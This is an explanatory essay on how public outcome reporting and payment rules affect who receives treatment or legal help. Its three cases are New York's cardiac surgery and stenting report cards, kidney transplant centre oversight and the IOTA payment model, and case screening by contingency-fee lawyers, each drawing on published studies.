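Deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York once reporting began, and supporters credit the report cards with saving lives. Critics replied that high-risk patients were going elsewhere. Omoigui and colleagues found in 1996 that a larger share of high-risk bypass patients left New York for surgery after the reports began. Peterson and colleagues (1998) tested this concern with national Medicare data, which include New Yorkers' operations in other states. They found no evidence that access to bypass surgery had declined, and reported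 that outcomes had "improved markedly", according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*.

These figures and those of Dranove and colleagues can both be correct. Total access did not fall, because surgeons performed more operations on healthier patients. Among people who had a bypass, Dranove and colleagues also found a lower one-year death rate in the reporting states, by about one percentage point. Peterson and colleagues had estimated a fall of 0.7 points in the thirty-day rate. Dranove and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement to the change in who had surgery.

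That explanation is probably incomplete, since some hospitals made changes that should have saved lives. Zhang describes a New York hospital that reviewed its results and found that two surgeons with little training in adult heart surgery were handling most of the urgent and difficult cases because its best surgeon was fully booked with planned operations. It hired another surgeon to take some of the planned work, gave the best surgeon more time for difficult cases, and asked the two with little training to stop doing bypasses.

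NBER's *Do Hospital Report Cards Matter?* (2011) describes Cutler, Huckman and Landrum's finding that publication affected both the number of patients and the later quality of care at hospitals with poor ratings. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* reports that the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each New York report. Their departure helped patients if they were as bad as their death rates suggested, but some may have been unlucky or taken cases that others refused.

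Zhang's own analysis suggests that publishing surgeons' death rates can undo part of the benefit of publishing hospitals' rates. A hospital that wants a low death rate has reason to give its riskiest patients to its best surgeons, but those surgeons may resist if their own rates are public. Among heart-attack patients who arrived through emergency departments, the matching of risky patients to better surgeons improved in Manhattan and Brooklyn, relative to the rest of the state, after the hospital reports came out, but weakened after the surgeon reports did. Zhang found no overall effect across New York State, and attributes part of the effect in Manhattan and Brooklyn to stronger competition between hospitals there.

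Access to the better surgeons was also unequal. *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (Commonwealth Fund, 2005) describes a study by Mukamel and colleagues, which found that patients with little education, particularly if they were black, had 12 to 30 percent higher odds than others of having a lower-quality surgeon. Those odds do not establish that publishing death rates widened the gap.

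Surgeons may have had less business to lose from a bad report than they feared. In Pennsylvania, 87 percent of the cardiologists told Schneider and Epstein that the guide had little or no influence on their referrals. Newswise's *Study Shows Cardiac Surgeon Report Cards Do Not Influence Referrals* (2013) describes the same finding in a later survey of 317 cardiologists in New York, after twenty years of reporting there.

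*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) suggests that surgeons might improve anyway because they care about their performance as well as money. Pennsylvania's first report cards gave surgeons new information about their own performance. Some of it didn't affect how many patients they could expect, so a surgeon who cared only about profit would have ignored it. Kolstad estimates that surgeons responded four times as strongly to this information as to profit incentives.

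If surgeons improve because they learn how they compare with other surgeons, a health department might get much of the benefit by sending each surgeon a confidential report. Surgeons would then have less reason to refuse high-risk patients. But Pennsylvania published its figures, and surgeons may have worked harder partly because their colleagues could read them.

### Stents and patients in shock

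The same dispute soon arose over coronary stenting, which doctors call percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI. A cardiologist threads a thin tube to the blocked artery, opens the artery, and usually leaves a small mesh tube, the stent, to hold it open. New York published stenting reports for 1995, 1997, 2000 and every year after that, according to *Myocardial Revascularization in New York State*.

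Patients in cardiogenic shock benefit greatly from having their arteries reopened, but about half of them die anyway. In a survey reported by American Medical News (2005), almost 80 percent of the New York cardiologists said that publishing death rates influenced whether they intervened in critically ill patients like these.

Treatment records support the same conclusion. *Impact of the New York State cardiac surgery and percutaneous coronary intervention reporting system* compares 220 shock patients in New York with 325 in other states. After adjustment for their condition, the New York patients had about half the odds of receiving a stent. They were about as likely to have a bypass but waited significantly longer for it. The study has no figures from before the reports began, so New York doctors may already have treated shock differently.

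Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) examined about 98,000 Medicare patients with heart attacks in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*. In 2010, 37.7 percent of patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania received a stent or similar treatment, compared with 42.7 percent in seven nearby states without public reporting. For patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the figures were 41.5 and 46.7 percent. Yet the overall death rate from heart attacks was no higher in the reporting states. Doctors there may have avoided some procedures that would not have helped. Refusals may also have harmed patients in shock without changing the overall death rate, because those patients were such a small group.

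Massachusetts began reporting during the study, which allowed a comparison over time. Its treatment rate for shock and cardiac arrest hardly changed, going from 44.2 to 43.9 percent, while the rate in the non-reporting states rose from 36.6 to 44.8 percent. Publication may have kept the Massachusetts rate from rising, or the other states may have been catching up.

Waldo and colleagues also found less stenting in New York and Massachusetts than in nearby states between 2005 and 2011, according to the American College of Cardiology's *A Closer Look at Public Reporting and Outcomes in AMI Patients* (2015).

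### What happened when New York stopped counting shock cases

In 2006, New York began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published death rates for stenting because of concern that doctors were avoiding them. The change, which was a trial at first and became permanent in 2008, let cardiologists treat these patients without risking a worse published rate.

McCabe and colleagues (2016) compared 2002–2005 with 2006–2012 in New York and four other states. They studied 45,977 patients with a heart attack and shock, a quarter of them in New York (NEJM Journal Watch). After adjustment, stenting became 28 percent more likely in New York and 9 percent more likely in the other states (Healio, *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI*, 2016). Deaths among these patients fell by 24 percent in New York (Mathias, *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public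 reporting improves outcomes*, 2016) and by about 9 percent in the other states (*With End of Public Reporting, Better Tx of Cardiogenic Shock in NY*, 2016).

Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016) studied the same change in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* and found less encouraging results. They matched shock patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan, which had no public reporting. The share who received a stent rose from 31.1 to 40.7 percent in New York and from 41.2 to 57.8 percent in Michigan. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. On these figures, the exclusion did not narrow the gap between New York and Michigan, and stenting for shock may have increased in New York only because it was increasing elsewhere too.

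The fall in deaths that McCabe and colleagues found is also too large for the extra procedures to explain. In Bangalore and colleagues' data, about 13 more of every hundred New York shock patients had a stent or bypass after the exclusion. At the SHOCK trial's rate of about 13 lives saved per hundred patients treated early, the extra procedures should have saved fewer than two lives per hundred shock patients. If half of all shock patients die, a 24 percent fall means 12 fewer deaths per hundred. Subtracting the improvement in other states leaves seven or eight. Other care may have improved faster in New York. Doctors may also have begun recording shock in milder cases, since the diagnosis now kept a patient out of the published figures.

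### Reporting since then

New York has continued to take difficult cases out of its stenting reports. In 2010 it began excluding selected patients with cardiac arrest and coma, according to *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017). It later decided to drop all emergency stenting from individual doctors' figures, starting with the report on 2018–2021. Hospitals' figures would still include those cases, according to *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* (Becker's Hospital Review), but a single death changes a hospital's rate much less than a doctor's.

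New York was still rating named bypass surgeons in its report on 2017–2019. Only one surgeon in the state had a death rate significantly below the statewide rate for bypass operations alone, according to Northwell Health's *Northwell cardiac surgery, cardiology programs rank among New York's best*. The United Kingdom is also among the few countries that publish results for named heart surgeons, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. After reviewing the research, they credit public reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes but warn that it may also lead surgeons to avoid high-risk cases. In *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) also describe the effect on outcomes as mostly positive, though results vary widely between studies.

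*Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Adi, Ramsis and colleagues, 2025) covers a large group of patients with a severe type of heart attack and shock at 11 hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors used invasive management for 87 percent of them. Of those patients, 27 percent died in hospital, compared with 81 percent of the rest, though much of that difference must reflect how ill the second group already was.

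When doctors held back, the reasons they most often recorded were doubt about the patient's brain function (35 percent), the wishes of the patient or family (29 percent) and other serious illness (25 percent). Adi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that risk aversion still seems to play a part. They could not measure how large a part, because they had no comparison group from a state without public reporting, and a doctor who held back to protect a death rate would be unlikely to write that in the notes.

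## Refusing organs and recipients when transplant centres are judged on survival

Researchers who study heart surgery have to infer refusals from who receives surgery. Refusals are better documented in kidney transplantation, because the American matching system records every offer of a dead donor's kidney to a waiting patient, whether the centre accepted it, and the centre's reason for any refusal.

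### What a centre controls

A transplant centre chooses which patients to put on its waiting list, which organs to accept for them and which patients to take off the list. A doctor refers a patient with kidney failure to the centre, and its selection committee decides whether they are fit for a transplant. Patients who are not listed stay on dialysis, which clears the blood of waste and usually takes two or three sessions a week.

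*Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (Ng, 2024) describes how centres receive and decline kidney offers. When a kidney becomes available, the system ranks the compatible patients and contacts several centres at once, because a kidney is unusable after 24 to 36 hours. Each centre has an hour to answer. A centre that declines does not have to tell the patient, who may never learn of the offer. A centre can also remove patients from the list, or mark them inactive so that they receive no offers.

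A centre's survival rate covers only patients who received a transplant, so it excludes everyone the centre turns away. Under the rules that Medicare introduced in 2007, a patient who died waiting did not count against the centre either.

### The 2007 conditions

Before 2007 the main overseer was the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the waiting list and the matching system. According to Ng, it had only twice recommended that the government withdraw a centre's certification. CMS worried that the lack of severe penalties was allowing quality to decline, and its *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) made results a condition of Medicare approval. Medicare is the main insurer for kidney transplants, so losing its approval can close a centre.

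Every six months the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, counted the deaths and failed grafts (transplanted kidneys) within a year of surgery among each centre's transplants from a two-and-a-half-year period. It compared each count with the number that a risk model predicted from the recorded condition of donors and recipients. According to *The Impact of CMS CoP on Kidney Transplant Waiting Times* (Schnier, McIntyre and colleagues, 2013), CMS flagged a centre if the count was more than 1.5 times the prediction, exceeded it by more than three cases, and was unlikely to be due to chance (a one-sided test at the 5 percent level). For example, a centre with 20 predicted deaths would be flagged if 31 patients died.

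A flagged centre had to carry out an improvement programme, and a second flag within 30 months put its certification and Medicare funding at risk. In the reports from 2007 to 2010, an average of nearly 10 percent of centres failed the standard for graft survival.

The registry published its risk model, so a centre could estimate its own ratio between reports. Surgeons told Ng that centres did this when the conditions first came in.

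### Removing people from the waiting list

Medical Xpress' *Does greater scrutiny of transplant centers create disparities for the sickest patients?* (2016) describes a study by Jesse Schold and colleagues of 315,796 candidates on the kidney waiting list from 2007 to 2014. Centres with low performance ratings removed candidates at a rate about 60 percent higher than other centres. The comparison adjusted for candidates' recorded characteristics, so sicker patients at low-rated centres are a less likely explanation, though illness that the registry does not record could still explain part of the gap.

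Candidates whom low-rated centres removed from the waiting list were less likely to die afterwards than those whom other centres removed. This suggests that low-rated centres applied a stricter standard and removed people whom another centre would have kept. Centres commonly remove people who have become too ill for surgery, and many of them soon die. If low-rated centres had removed more candidates only because more were dying, deaths after removal should have been at least as common there. The people removed under the stricter standard may still have been sicker than most who stayed on the list, which is why the researchers saw a threat to the sickest patients' access to transplants.

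Transplant rates also fell after a low rating. Centres may have been avoiding risky cases to protect their ratings, but they may also have done fewer operations while they corrected real faults. Schold pointed out that many studies have found that even patients with several risk factors live longer with a transplant. Some of the patients removed from waiting lists therefore probably lost years of life, unless another centre listed them.

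### Fewer transplants and longer waits

Ouayogodé (2019) compared centres that met the 2007 standards with centres that did not, using data from 2003 to 2010. Relative to average centres, 12 percent of transplants shifted away from the low performers, and new registrations there fell by 15 percent. Their graft failure rate also fell by 2 percentage points per six-month period. Either their care improved or they stopped using riskier organs and accepting riskier patients, and Ouayogodé could not tell which. White, Zinsser and colleagues (2013), in *Kidney Transplant Volume and Outcomes Trends*, also found a decline in excess graft failures around the time the standards took effect, and listed better care and changed selection as possible causes.

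Schnier and colleagues studied waiting times using records of 28,839 transplants and 79,725 people still waiting. At any given moment, patients whose centre had failed a standard during their wait were 56 to 66 percent less likely to receive a transplant than other patients. Much of this gap may be an artefact, because the researchers counted a patient as affected if the centre failed at any point during the wait, and a longer wait gives the centre more chances to fail.

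When a centre failed its survival assessment, the chance of a transplant fell more for heavier patients and for those whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys. It fell less for patients with high blood pressure and, in some analyses, for those with diabetes. Centres get credit in the registry's model for treating people with diabetes. Schnier and colleagues suggest that centres may have preferred healthier patients and patients whose risk the model accounted for.

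### Declining kidneys near the threshold

Ng's study gives the best evidence on organ offers. It reconstructs each centre's running ratio on the day of each offer from 2003 to 2012. Centres with a ratio below 0.5 were at little risk under the new conditions, so the study uses the change in their behaviour after 2007 as a baseline. Compared with them, centres at the 1.5 threshold became 6.1 percentage points less likely to accept a kidney, a fall of 22 percent from the average acceptance rate. Centres still below the threshold, which CMS had not yet flagged, also became more selective. Small centres reacted more strongly than large ones.

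Centres well below the threshold were choosier about risky combinations of patient and kidney than about safe ones. This difference disappeared close to the threshold, where centres declined safe and risky combinations alike. In a *New York Times* article that Ng quotes, the transplant surgeon Lloyd Ratner said "You can always find a reason to turn organs down" when describing the period after a couple of bad outcomes.

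Some flagged centres signed a Systems Improvement Agreement with CMS, which let them try to correct their faults before losing approval. Bowring, Nicholas and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction in Kidney Offer Acceptance at Centers Undergoing Systems Improvement Agreements*, found that these centres also accepted a smaller share of the kidneys they were offered. Acceptance fell by 9.7 percentage points for higher-quality kidneys and by 2.2 points for the rest. Centres probably accepted few of the lower-quality kidneys to begin with, which would leave less room for a fall.

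Despite these refusals, Ng found little change in deaths, either among transplant recipients or among everyone who had received a first offer. The share of kidneys left unused also stayed fairly steady. Ng concludes that kidneys refused by centres worried about the conditions usually went to patients further down the list, at centres with less reason to worry, so the conditions mainly changed who received a transplant. But Ng counted deaths only within a year, and the harm of staying on dialysis may take longer to appear.

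### Whether risky kidneys really lowered the score

Many transplant staff believed that accepting a risky kidney made their programme more likely to be flagged for poor outcomes. Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality*, tested this belief using transplants at 229 adult kidney programmes from January 2012 to June 2014. They ranked donor kidneys by risk from 0 to 100 percent using the Kidney Donor Profile Index, and treated the riskiest 15 percent as high-risk.

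High-risk kidneys failed more often, but after the registry's risk adjustment, the link between the index and failure disappeared. Programmes that used many high-risk kidneys had no worse ratings than those that used few. The researchers then applied a stricter rule, under which the network would review a programme only if it also performed badly on its low-risk or its high-risk transplants taken separately. This rule picked out the same 30 programmes. All 30 had worse results than expected with low-risk kidneys, so high-risk kidneys could not fully explain their poor performance.

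They also estimated how ratings would change if centres transplanted the kidneys they currently discard. They matched each discarded kidney to a transplanted one with a similar index and donor age, assumed the same outcome, and recalculated every programme's rating. The new ratings were almost identical to the old ones, with a correlation above 0.98.

The weakest part of the simulation is its assumption that a discarded kidney would have done as well as its match. Centres discard many kidneys for reasons the index leaves out, such as damaged blood vessels. The comparison of programmes has a similar limit, because programmes that use many high-risk kidneys may be unusually skilled or good at spotting the sound ones. An earlier study by Schold and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They examined pairs of kidneys from the same donor, which share the donor's unrecorded weaknesses, and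 found the same gap between high-rated and low-rated centres as among unpaired kidneys.

Snyder and colleagues could not rule out that unrecorded illness in recipients lowers some programmes' ratings. Most of the team worked for the registry whose model they were testing, but Schold, who led the study of waiting-list removals, was also a co-author. The two studies' findings can both be true, because centres may avoid risky cases whether or not those cases would hurt their scores.

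### Avoidance based on a mistaken belief

If Snyder and colleagues are right, a centre that refused high-risk kidneys to protect its rating denied its patients transplants without any benefit to the rating. When the risk-adjustment model predicts a kidney's risk correctly, accepting that kidney raises the centre's expected and actual failures by the same amount on average.

The mistake could last because a surgeon remembers a graft that failed, while the matching increase in expected failures appears only in a statistical report. A centre that always refuses such kidneys also never finds out how accepting them would have affected its rating. Snyder and colleagues cite an informal survey at a transplant managers' meeting in 2009, in which respondents from low-performing centres were more likely to have tightened their selection because of the threat of a poor rating.

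Centres had some reason to fear that risky transplants would hurt their ratings. Even when risk adjustment is correct on average, two unlucky deaths can hurt a small centre's rating, and Ng's finding that small centres were more selective is consistent with a fear of bad luck. The adjustment also can't account for a recipient's heart disease if the registry hasn't recorded it. The fear seems most clearly mistaken for large programmes that refuse kidneys whose risk the index already measures.

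Better information might correct a mistaken belief without any change to the score. But Snyder and colleagues accept that leaving risky transplants out of the count could encourage centres to perform them, even without a statistical justification. The network tried this in March 2017, when it stopped counting transplants of high-risk kidneys into high-risk recipients in its flagging rule. Wey, Salkowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Changes in OPTN Oversight of Kidney Programs*, found that the odds of a high-risk donor's kidneys being used rose by 27 percent. But the odds also rose by 16 percent for lower-risk donors, whom the change did not affect, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlapped. As with New York's exclusion of shock patients, the exemption may have had some effect, but much of the increase probably had other causes.

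### Repeal, and a wider set of measures

In September 2019 CMS dropped the outcome standard for centres seeking re-approval. *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019), from the American Society of Transplant Surgeons (ASTS), quotes the agency's explanation that its rules had led some programmes to avoid certain patients, which wasted some organs. Ng's data, however, do not show an increase in wasted kidneys up to 2012. ASTS had lobbied for the repeal for more than three years, arguing that the standard duplicated the network's reviews. New programmes still face an outcome requirement, which CMS's *The Standard Organ Transplant Program Survey Protocol* (2026) lists under initial approval.

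The network still reviewed one-year survival. In December 2021 its board replaced that single test with four measures, described in OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (2021). Two of them cover graft survival, one for the first 90 days and one for the rest of the first year. The other two concern patients who are still waiting:

- The offer acceptance ratio compares the offers a programme accepts with the number a risk model predicts. The network reviews an adult programme that is probably below 0.30, meaning that it accepts fewer than three offers for every ten expected. Reviews on this measure were to begin no earlier than July 2023.
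- The pre-transplant mortality ratio compares deaths after listing and before any transplant with the number predicted. A programme that is probably above 1.75 faces review, beginning no earlier than July 2024.

The mortality measure also counts deaths after removal from the list, so a centre can no longer improve its record by removing a dying patient, but it can still decline to list that patient. In comments on OPTN's *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System*, Massachusetts General Hospital's transplant centre wrote that centres were already holding patients back until an organ offer was more likely. The University of Pennsylvania's hospital also expected more cautious listing. Both hospitals would be subject to the rules they were commenting on, but none of the four measures would detect the practice.

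Massachusetts General also objected to offer filters, which let a centre tell the matching system not to offer it certain kinds of organ. Filters save time when the centre would never use those organs, but they also reduce the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so a centre can raise its ratio without accepting more kidneys.

### Paying for volume under IOTA

The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model is meant to give hospitals a reason to perform more transplants. CMS chose 103 hospitals by randomly sampling the areas in which organs are recovered, and launched the six-year model on 1 July 2025. Participation is compulsory for the chosen hospitals, and those in the remaining areas serve as a comparison group, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

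The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medicare is experimenting with how it pays for kidney transplants* shows how the 100 points are divided, and CODE Technology's *Addressing the Gaps in Kidney Transplantation with the IOTA Model* gives the volume limits.

| Measure | Points | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 60 | Transplants compared with the hospital's own target: full points at 125 percent of it, none below 75 percent |
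| Offer acceptance | 20 | Accepted offers compared with the number a risk model predicts |
| Graft survival | 20 | Share of all the hospital's transplants under the model that still work, ranked nationally |

The volume target is the hospital's average over earlier years, increased in line with national growth. Graft survival is cumulative, so a kidney that fails in its third year still counts, and the one-year mark has no special importance.

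A hospital that scores above 60 earns a bonus of (score − 60)/40 × $15,000 per Medicare transplant. A hospital that scores below 40 pays a penalty of (40 − score)/40 × $2,000 per Medicare transplant, starting in the second year. With 100 Medicare transplants, a hospital would earn $750,000 for a score of 80 and pay $100,000 for a score of 20. CMS (2024) first proposed a maximum bonus of $8,000 per transplant and raised it after hospitals commented.

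Volume has by far the largest weight, but a hospital with all 60 volume points and none for the other measures would receive no bonus. Beyond those 60, each point for graft survival is worth $375 per Medicare transplant, so hospitals still have a financial reason to care which patients receive kidneys.

The Increasing Organ Transplant Access model did not adjust graft survival scores for risk in its first year. CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) reports that commenters warned hospitals would choose healthier patients and refuse older candidates or less promising organs, which would defeat the model's purpose. CMS had considered adjusting for donor age, recipient age and diabetes, but thought these factors were not enough. It went ahead without any adjustment because it expected the effect to be small in a year without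 penalties.

CMS added risk adjustment from July 2026, using a modified version of the registry's method. It had earlier decided against proposing that method because critics said it encouraged centres to avoid risk, and because it worried that hospitals would find it hard to interpret. Many hospitals asked for risk adjustment anyway. CMS also removed most multi-organ transplants from the calculation and changed how it awards points. Under CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*, the top eighth of hospitals earn 20 points for graft survival and the bottom eighth earn none.

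Other changes require participating hospitals to disclose more of their decisions. They must publish their criteria for listing patients and keep them up to date. When a hospital makes a Medicare patient inactive on the waiting list, it must tell the patient and explain why within ten days.

In the model's first nine months, transplants rose by 5 percent at 97 participating centres and fell by 3 percent at 80 others, according to *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care* (McNulty, 2026). Because CMS chose the areas at random, this comparison is more trustworthy than the earlier ones between flagged and unflagged centres. But both groups draw on the same national supply of donated kidneys, so some of the participants' gain may have come from kidneys that other centres would have used. More of that supply could be used, since centres discard about a third of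 the transplantable kidneys recovered each year, according to the research organisation AIR (2026). The nine-month figures cover only the number of transplants, so they do not show whether the extra kidneys went to patients whom centres used to refuse.

Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist who co-wrote the analysis and works at a participating centre, thinks the penalty is too small to change the behaviour of centres that believe they cannot improve. Centres also still face the network's survival reviews. In March 2026 the American Society of Nephrology wrote that some programmes remain cautious about accepting organ offers because even a small change in outcomes can affect their standing with the network.

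## Screening of cases by lawyers paid a share of the award

An American lawyer who takes an injury case usually risks money, whereas a surgeon who takes a hard case risks a worse published death rate and a transplant centre may risk its standing with regulators. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer's only pay is a share of the award, most often a third. The lawyer also advances expenses, such as expert witnesses' fees, and the client repays them only if the case brings in money. American lawyers, unlike English barristers, have no general duty to accept a client, so they can screen cases before they commit any money.

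### The screening rule

A lawyer who cares only about average income accepts a case when

s × p × A > C.

Here s is the lawyer's share, p is the chance of winning, A is the award, and C is the cost of the lawyer's hours plus any expenses the client is unlikely to repay.

Suppose a client has a $90,000 claim with a 60 percent chance of success. A lawyer paid a third of the award would receive $30,000 for a win, or $18,000 on average. If the case costs $20,000 to run, the lawyer refuses it, even though the claim is worth $54,000 on average, because the lawyer would bear the whole cost and receive only a third of the award.

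Under this rule, a lawyer accepts a case only if p > C/(sA), which in this example means a chance of winning above 67 percent. The threshold is higher for smaller awards, so a lawyer may refuse a small claim that is almost certain to win. A $50,000 claim with a 95 percent chance of winning would bring the lawyer about $15,800 on average, less than the $20,000 cost of the case.

When lawyers are paid a share of the award, people with equal injuries can have unequal chances of finding one. American courts award economic damages for losses such as wages and medical bills, and noneconomic damages for harms such as pain. Suppose an engineer and a retired person each lose the use of a hand through someone else's negligence. Each could win $60,000 for pain, but the engineer could also win $90,000 for lost pay. If the lawyer receives a third of the award and each case has a 60 percent chance of success,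 the expected fee is $30,000 for the engineer's case and $12,000 for the retired person's. If each case costs the lawyer $20,000 to run, the lawyer takes only the engineer's.

Average income is a reasonable guide for lawyers with many cases. Krishnan and Kritzer (1999), in *Lawyers Seeking Clients, Clients Seeking Lawyers*, compare a lawyer's caseload to a portfolio of risky investments, in which gains on some cases make up for losses on others.

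### How many cases lawyers turn away

*Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees* (Kritzer 2002) reports a 1995 survey in which 455 Wisconsin lawyers gave usable answers about how many people contacted them and how many they took on. The average lawyer accepted 49 percent of contacts. Lawyers with more contacts accepted a smaller share, so only 34 percent of all contacts led to an agreement. The seven lawyers with more than 1,000 contacts a year accepted 8 percent.

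Doubt about whether the other side was legally at fault accounted for 47 percent of refusals. Low damages accounted for 17 percent and a combination of the two for 13 percent. Most of the other refusals were for cases outside the lawyer's field or for reasons the survey did not list.

The 47 percent includes baseless claims as well as sound ones that would be difficult to prove, and the survey cannot separate them. The refusals for low damages alone, roughly one contact in nine, are easier to interpret because money was the only objection. Some of the people turned away may have found another lawyer, and some of the claims were probably too small to cover the cost of pursuing them.

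### Medical malpractice

Screening is much stricter in medical malpractice, where a case needs expensive medical experts. Shepherd (2014), in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, surveyed 259 lawyers who mainly represented injured patients. Of those who answered the question, 76.8 percent rejected more than 90 percent of the cases they screened. An earlier RAND survey found almost the same figure. The most common main reason for rejecting a case was insufficient damages (39 percent), followed by unclear evidence of malpractice (29 percent), unclear causation (19 percent) and the complexity and expense of the claim (12 percent).

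Shepherd also asked how large the damages must be for a case to be worth taking. The last two columns below show the results of applying the screening rule to the median answers.

| Chance of winning | Median minimum damages | Expected award | One-third share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | $237,500 | $79,000 |
| 51% | $500,000 | $255,000 | $85,000 |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $83,000 |

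The lawyers wanted an expected fee of about $80,000 whatever the odds of winning, as the rule predicts if cases cost about the same to run. Expenses averaged about $58,000 in cases that settled and $97,000 in cases that won a jury verdict.

The survey probably overstates how strictly lawyers screen cases. Shepherd emailed 23,026 addresses, many of them out of date or belonging to lawyers in other fields, and could not calculate a response rate. Lawyers worried about their practice may have been more likely to reply. In insurers' records from 1985 to 2010, the median payment for a patient's death was at most $150,000. Patients without a lawyer almost never win a payment, so lawyers must have taken many cases that ended well below $250,000. Either they accept smaller cases than they say, or they often recover less than they expected.

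Shepherd uses the same records to argue that 95 percent of malpractice victims would find it extremely difficult to get a lawyer unless their damages were unusually large for their type of injury. That conclusion relies on the stated minimums, so it is probably too pessimistic as well.

### What happened when Texas capped damages

In 2003 Texas capped noneconomic damages in malpractice and nursing home cases. ABA Journal's *Tort Reform Texas Style* reports that the cap was $250,000 for all the doctors in a case combined, and up to $750,000 in total if two or more hospitals were also liable. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the magazine that the higher total was unrealistic and that they assumed $250,000.

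Governor Rick Perry said the law would remove lawyers' incentive to file frivolous suits. In the screening rule, however, a cap reduces the award, A, most for people with little lost income. Suppose a malpractice case costs $80,000 to run and a retired patient could win $600,000, all of it for pain. Without a cap, a lawyer paid one-third of the award would need a 40 percent chance of winning. With a $250,000 cap on damages for pain, the lawyer would need a 96 percent chance. For a patient who could also win $600,000 in lost earnings, the cap would raise the required chance only from 20 to 28 percent.

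Daniels and Martin (2018), in *Damage Caps and Access to Justice*, tested for this pattern in a 2006 survey of 460 Texas plaintiffs' lawyers. They described three clients with the same injury, caused either by a doctor or by a large truck. The cap did not apply to truck crashes. The table shows the percentage of lawyers who would have taken the case or referred it to a colleague in 2006 and five years earlier.

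| Client | Malpractice, 2001 | Malpractice, 2006 | Truck crash, 2001 | Truck crash, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired man, 70 | 87% | 28% | 95% | 89% |
| Employed man, 45 | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |
| Stay-at-home mother, 45 | 93% | 37% | 95% | 93% |

The truck cases make it unlikely that lawyers had become choosier about every kind of case. But the lawyers were recalling their attitudes of five years earlier, and many opposed the cap, so they may have exaggerated the change. Comparing answers given at the time avoids the problem of memory. Of 106 lawyers who did some malpractice work and answered surveys in both 2000 and 2006, 60 percent reported a smaller share of malpractice cases in the second survey than in the first, and 27 percent reported a larger share.

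Malpractice filings in Harris County, which includes Houston, fell from an average of 435 a year in 1997–2002 to 233 in 2004–2008. This count has no comparison county and does not separate sound claims from baseless ones. The interviews do include sound claims that became unattractive to lawyers. One lawyer had won a settlement of more than $1.2 million for a woman whose surgeon removed her breast without first doing the test that would have shown the lump was benign. The lawyer would now turn the same claim away because she had no economic damages and the cap would limit it to $250,000.

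Another lawyer used to take nursing home cases that involved long periods of neglect and needed eight to ten experts. Under the cap, even a full $250,000 award would leave the client nothing after a $100,000 fee, $100,000 of expenses and $50,000 owed to public insurers. This lawyer now looks for simple cases, such as one in which a resident on a puréed diet choked to death on a hot dog.

### Baseless claims and clients without money

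Unlike a contingency-fee lawyer, a lawyer paid by the hour earns money from a hopeless case as long as the client keeps paying. In *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, Helland and Tabarrok (2003) compared state courts in 1992 and examined Florida malpractice claims before and after the state limited contingency fees. They found that hourly fees led to more low-quality suits and slower settlements. This supports the view that contingency fees filter out weak claims, but the study covered only claims that people pursued, so it cannot measure how many sound claims lawyers turned away.

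Contingency fees also give people without savings a way to sue. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analysed the statements that New York lawyers must file when they close a contingency-fee case. The claims came disproportionately from poor neighbourhoods. This may be partly because poorer people have more accidents, but few of them could have paid a lawyer by the hour.

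Most people whom contingency-fee lawyers refuse cannot realistically hire a lawyer by the hour instead. Screening therefore leaves some sound claims without a lawyer, though banning contingency fees would probably leave many more. The more useful question is whether lawyers would accept more sound claims under a different version of the fee.

### Whether lawyers charge more for risky cases

A higher share could make a risky case worth taking for the lawyer. In the $90,000 example, a 40 percent share would be worth $21,600 on average, enough to cover the lawyer's $20,000 cost. The client could then expect $32,400 on average instead of going without a lawyer.

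Engstrom and Holland Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, argue that lawyers do not compete on price in this way, since the share they usually take stays much the same over time, across kinds of case and between better and worse lawyers. A 2024 draft of the paper quotes the law professor Lester Brickman, who says lawyers charge a standard fee whatever risk or work they expect.

Kritzer calls the standard one-third fee a myth. In the Wisconsin survey, about 60 percent of cases had a flat one-third fee, but 31 percent had a percentage that varied, usually with how far the case went. A common arrangement was a quarter of the award if the case settled without much trial preparation, a third after that, and 40 percent or more on appeal. For certain risky cases, one lawyer insisted on half of the award if the case went to trial. Another charged 5 percent or less when fault was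 clear, the injury was severe and the insurer quickly paid the most its policy allowed.

Lawyers also sometimes take less than the agreed share. They did so in 18 percent of the Wisconsin cases in which the client recovered money. *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2015) likewise reports that lawyers at 124 firms often reduced or waived the fee when the recovery was low.

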